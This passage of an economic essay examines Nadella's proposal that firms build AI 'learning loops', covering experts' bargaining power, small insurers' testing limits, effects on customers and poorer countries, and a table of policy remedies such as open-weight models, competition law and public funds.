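Michael Feldstein (2026), in *Satya Nadella’s Insights on the Future of Organic Intelligence (OI)*, admires the essay and thinks Nadella sincerely wants workers to do well, but objects that the learning loop only guarantees that the company does. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that people work in firms, rather than selling their services separately, because firms make it cheaper to coordinate work. But Uber uses software to coordinate drivers without employing them, so a cheaper way of organising work can leave workers with less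 protection.

Feldstein fears something similar inside Nadella's company. An employee has an idea, the AI absorbs it, and the company can pass it to lower-paid staff who only need to follow the AI's guidance. The employee stays valuable only by having more ideas, an arrangement Feldstein calls "extractive" rather than "compounding."

Suppose an experienced claims handler saves her insurer $60,000 a year more than a novice would. The insurer then trains a system on her corrections, and a novice who uses it can achieve 70 per cent of that extra saving. If she resigned, the insurer would now lose $18,000 a year instead of $60,000, so she has less bargaining power when she asks for a raise.

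One insurer's learning loop would do little harm to her pay at first, because she could move to an insurer without one, which would still gain the full $60,000 by hiring her. If every insurer follows Nadella's advice, those offers shrink too, and none has reason to pay her more than $18,000 above a novice's wage. Experts' pay could therefore fall a lot if a whole industry adopts learning loops.

Nadella could reply that her next idea will be worth more than before. If she notices a new kind of fraud, the system can look for it in every claim that afternoon, whereas she could once have caught it only in her own files. But it is hard for her to charge for that gain, because the insurer can't tell what the idea is worth until she explains it, and once she has typed it into the system, the insurer has it. She is in the same position as Arrow's inventor and the companies that Nadella says pay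 for AI twice. He wants new protection for companies that reveal what they know to an AI supplier. The same reasoning would support protecting employees who reveal what they know to their employer, but he does not propose that.

An employer would answer that wages already pay for this. The handler learned much of her trade on the insurer's cases and at its expense, and employers generally own what their staff produce at work. British law does entitle employees to extra compensation for patented inventions of outstanding benefit to the employer. In *Shanks v Unilever* (2019), the Supreme Court awarded Ian Shanks £2 million for a blood-sugar sensor he had invented in 1982, from which Unilever had earned about £24 million. But a correction to a claims file isn't patentable, so the handler could expect nothing under this rule.

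The evidence on jobs so far doesn't show experts losing out. In the American payroll records, the losses fell on young workers rather than their older colleagues. But most of those records predate companies' efforts to build systems that capture what experienced staff know, so they are a poor guide to what happens once many companies have such systems.

Feldstein proposes that the system record who contributed each idea. The employee would keep that information in a Learning and Employment Record, a digital account of skills in a standard format, stored outside the company. The insurer would still own its fraud test, but the handler could prove to another employer that she knew how to devise one. Feldstein adds that a system that can recognise a new skill could also suggest which colleagues would benefit from learning it.

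He works for 1EdTech, which maintains the main standards for these records, so he too is recommending something close to his employer's business. The record would help people who keep inventing new methods more than someone whose best skill is already in every insurer's system, and it gives nobody a share of the savings. Employers also have a reason to resist it, because a record that identifies their best people would help competitors hire them.

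### Companies too small for a loop

A company needs enough cases to tell whether a change has improved its system. Suppose a new version gets 6 per cent of claims right that the old one got wrong, and 4 per cent wrong that the old one got right. With *n* test claims, it leads by 0.02*n*, while chance alone would typically produce a gap of √(0.10*n*). To be reasonably sure that the lead is real, it should be about twice that gap:

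0.02*n* = 2√(0.10*n*), so *n* = 1,000

An insurer with a million claims a year receives 1,000 in about nine hours. A small insurer with 500 a year would take two years to receive that many, and by then both versions would be out of date.

Big improvements are easier to detect. If the new version fixed 22 per cent of claims and spoiled 2 per cent, about 24 test claims would be enough. A small company can therefore use a private test to choose between a good model and a bad one, or to find a serious fault in its instructions. It can also write down its rules for an AI model to consult, which doesn't require a large set of records. But if it makes hundreds of small changes, which Nadella calls hill-climbing, it can't know which ones worked.

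Tuning a model makes even less sense for an insurer that small. In the earlier example, tuning cost $200,000 and cut the model's cost by 45 cents a claim, which would save the small insurer $225 a year.

A small insurer could instead buy from a software company that learns from hundreds of small insurers. This may well be its best choice, but the software company would then own what it learned, much as Nadella fears the AI laboratories will. The insurers could also own a system together. Land O'Lakes, whose butter model Microsoft uses as an advertisement, is a cooperative. Members of an insurance cooperative would give up some of their advantages over one another to keep up with much larger competitors.

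### Policyholders and poorer countries

Customers don't always gain when companies protect what they know. In the example with ten insurers, policyholders saved $95 million a year because five sellers offered the best underwriters' skill to every insurer. If the first insurer had kept the skill to itself and the others had found no substitute, policyholders would have saved nothing.

Suppose instead that the other nine insurers each build their own learning loop for $3 million a year and find the same $100 saving on a policy. Each has 100,000 policies, so the loop costs $30 a policy and the total cost per policy falls from $1,000 to $930. Competition lowers the premium by the same amount, and policyholders save $70 million. That is $25 million less than when the insurers rented the skill, because nine companies are paying separately to learn the same thing.

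The duplication has some value. Separate teams may discover different things, and an insurer has more reason to look for a discovery if it expects to keep it for a while. But an insurer with only 10,000 policies would have to spend $300 per policy to save $100. If companies in an industry need loops to survive, the smallest may sell to larger ones, and having fewer insurers would weaken competition over premiums.

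Nadella hopes value will flow to "every country" as well as every company. Even Britain's government has said the country cannot "own the AI stack", particularly the layers that need the most capital. A Kenyan insurer could own its records and tests and keep any money they save, but it would probably run them on an American company's cloud and pay in foreign currency.

Countries that do office work for others have a more direct problem. If a team in Manila handles claims for an American insurer, each correction it makes to the AI improves a system that belongs to the insurer. If the insurer later needs half as many people, the savings go to the insurer or its customers in the United States, while workers in the Philippines lose their wages. Nadella's advice would make this transfer more efficient. Cheap models might still benefit the country overall, for instance by helping local companies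 offer services they couldn't afford before, but those gains would come from the price of models, not from owning loops.

### What other remedies would change

Governments and AI developers could try to spread the gains in other ways. They would help different people.

| Remedy | Helps most | Does little for |
|---|---|---|
| More open-weight models | Small companies, customers, poorer countries | Workers whom AI replaces |
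| Competition law | Competing software and cloud companies, and then their customers | Workers |
| Rules on moving data and tuned models | Companies that already have a learning loop | Companies without one |
| Taxes or a public fund | Residents of the country that collects the money | People elsewhere |

**Open-weight models** come closest to what Nadella wants without requiring every company to become an AI developer. Competition between sellers keeps them cheap, and a company that tunes its own copy can move it to another cloud provider. The main objection is that nobody can recall a published model. After researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic added a new filter. The maker of an open-weight model could not have done that for copies people had already downloaded. The risk grows with the model's abilities, so the objection is much weaker for a model that sorts insurance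 claims than for one that can find and exploit flaws in software.

**Competition law** could stop a cloud provider from using its other products to hold on to customers, but it is very slow. The CMA found in July 2025 that Microsoft's licences were reducing competition. If it gives Microsoft the new status in February 2027, more than 18 months will have passed, and it will still have to write and consult on any rule. In the first year or so of that wait, Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew twelvefold. A regulator could easily spend years fixing a market that has since changed. The threat of action can work faster. Microsoft and Amazon lengthened their free switching periods on the day the CMA announced that it would hold off on a cloud investigation, and Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026) reports that the CMA still has a cloud investigation under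 review.

Lawmakers could also extend **the right to move data** to tuned models. The Data Act covers the data that customers put into a cloud service or generate by using it, but not the provider's trade secrets. The insurer could probably take its records and corrections, but not the weights of a proprietary model it had paid to tune. If the right covered those weights, the provider would object that a tuned model is almost entirely its own work, so handing over the weights would give away the original model too. If tuning produced only a small add-on, the provider could safely release that, but the add-on is useless without the model it modifies. A more practical rule might require the provider to let customers run the tuned model on another cloud for a reasonable fee. Regulators would then have to decide what was reasonable, and a provider that disliked their decision could stop offering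 tuning, as most frontier laboratories already have.

**Taxes and public funds** are the only remedy of the four that could send money directly to people who lose their jobs, whether or not they helped train an AI model. A tax on the profits of the model companies would currently raise very little, since Anthropic and OpenAI both made operating losses in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia and the cloud businesses of Amazon and Google made a combined profit of $106 billion that quarter. An extra 10 per cent tax on profits at that rate would raise about $42 billion a year, or roughly $125 for each American, though much of the profit is unrelated to AI and some of it comes from abroad.

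A fund that owned shares in the AI companies would gain from their future growth even while they made losses. But it would give the government a financial interest in their success. If the public owned half of Anthropic, as most respondents to the Verasight poll would like, any rule that forced down the price of Claude or delayed a risky model would reduce the public's wealth. Norway has taxed, owned and regulated oil companies for decades, so this conflict of interest is manageable, but it would be harder to manage if most of the citizens' dividends came from two or three firms.

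A national fund would also pay only that nation's residents. The Kenyan insurer's fees would contribute to the profits, and the claims handlers in Manila would have helped train the system that replaced them, but an American fund would pay no dividend to people in Kenya or the Philippines. Their governments could tax domestic AI sales, but this might make the models more expensive for the local companies that need them.
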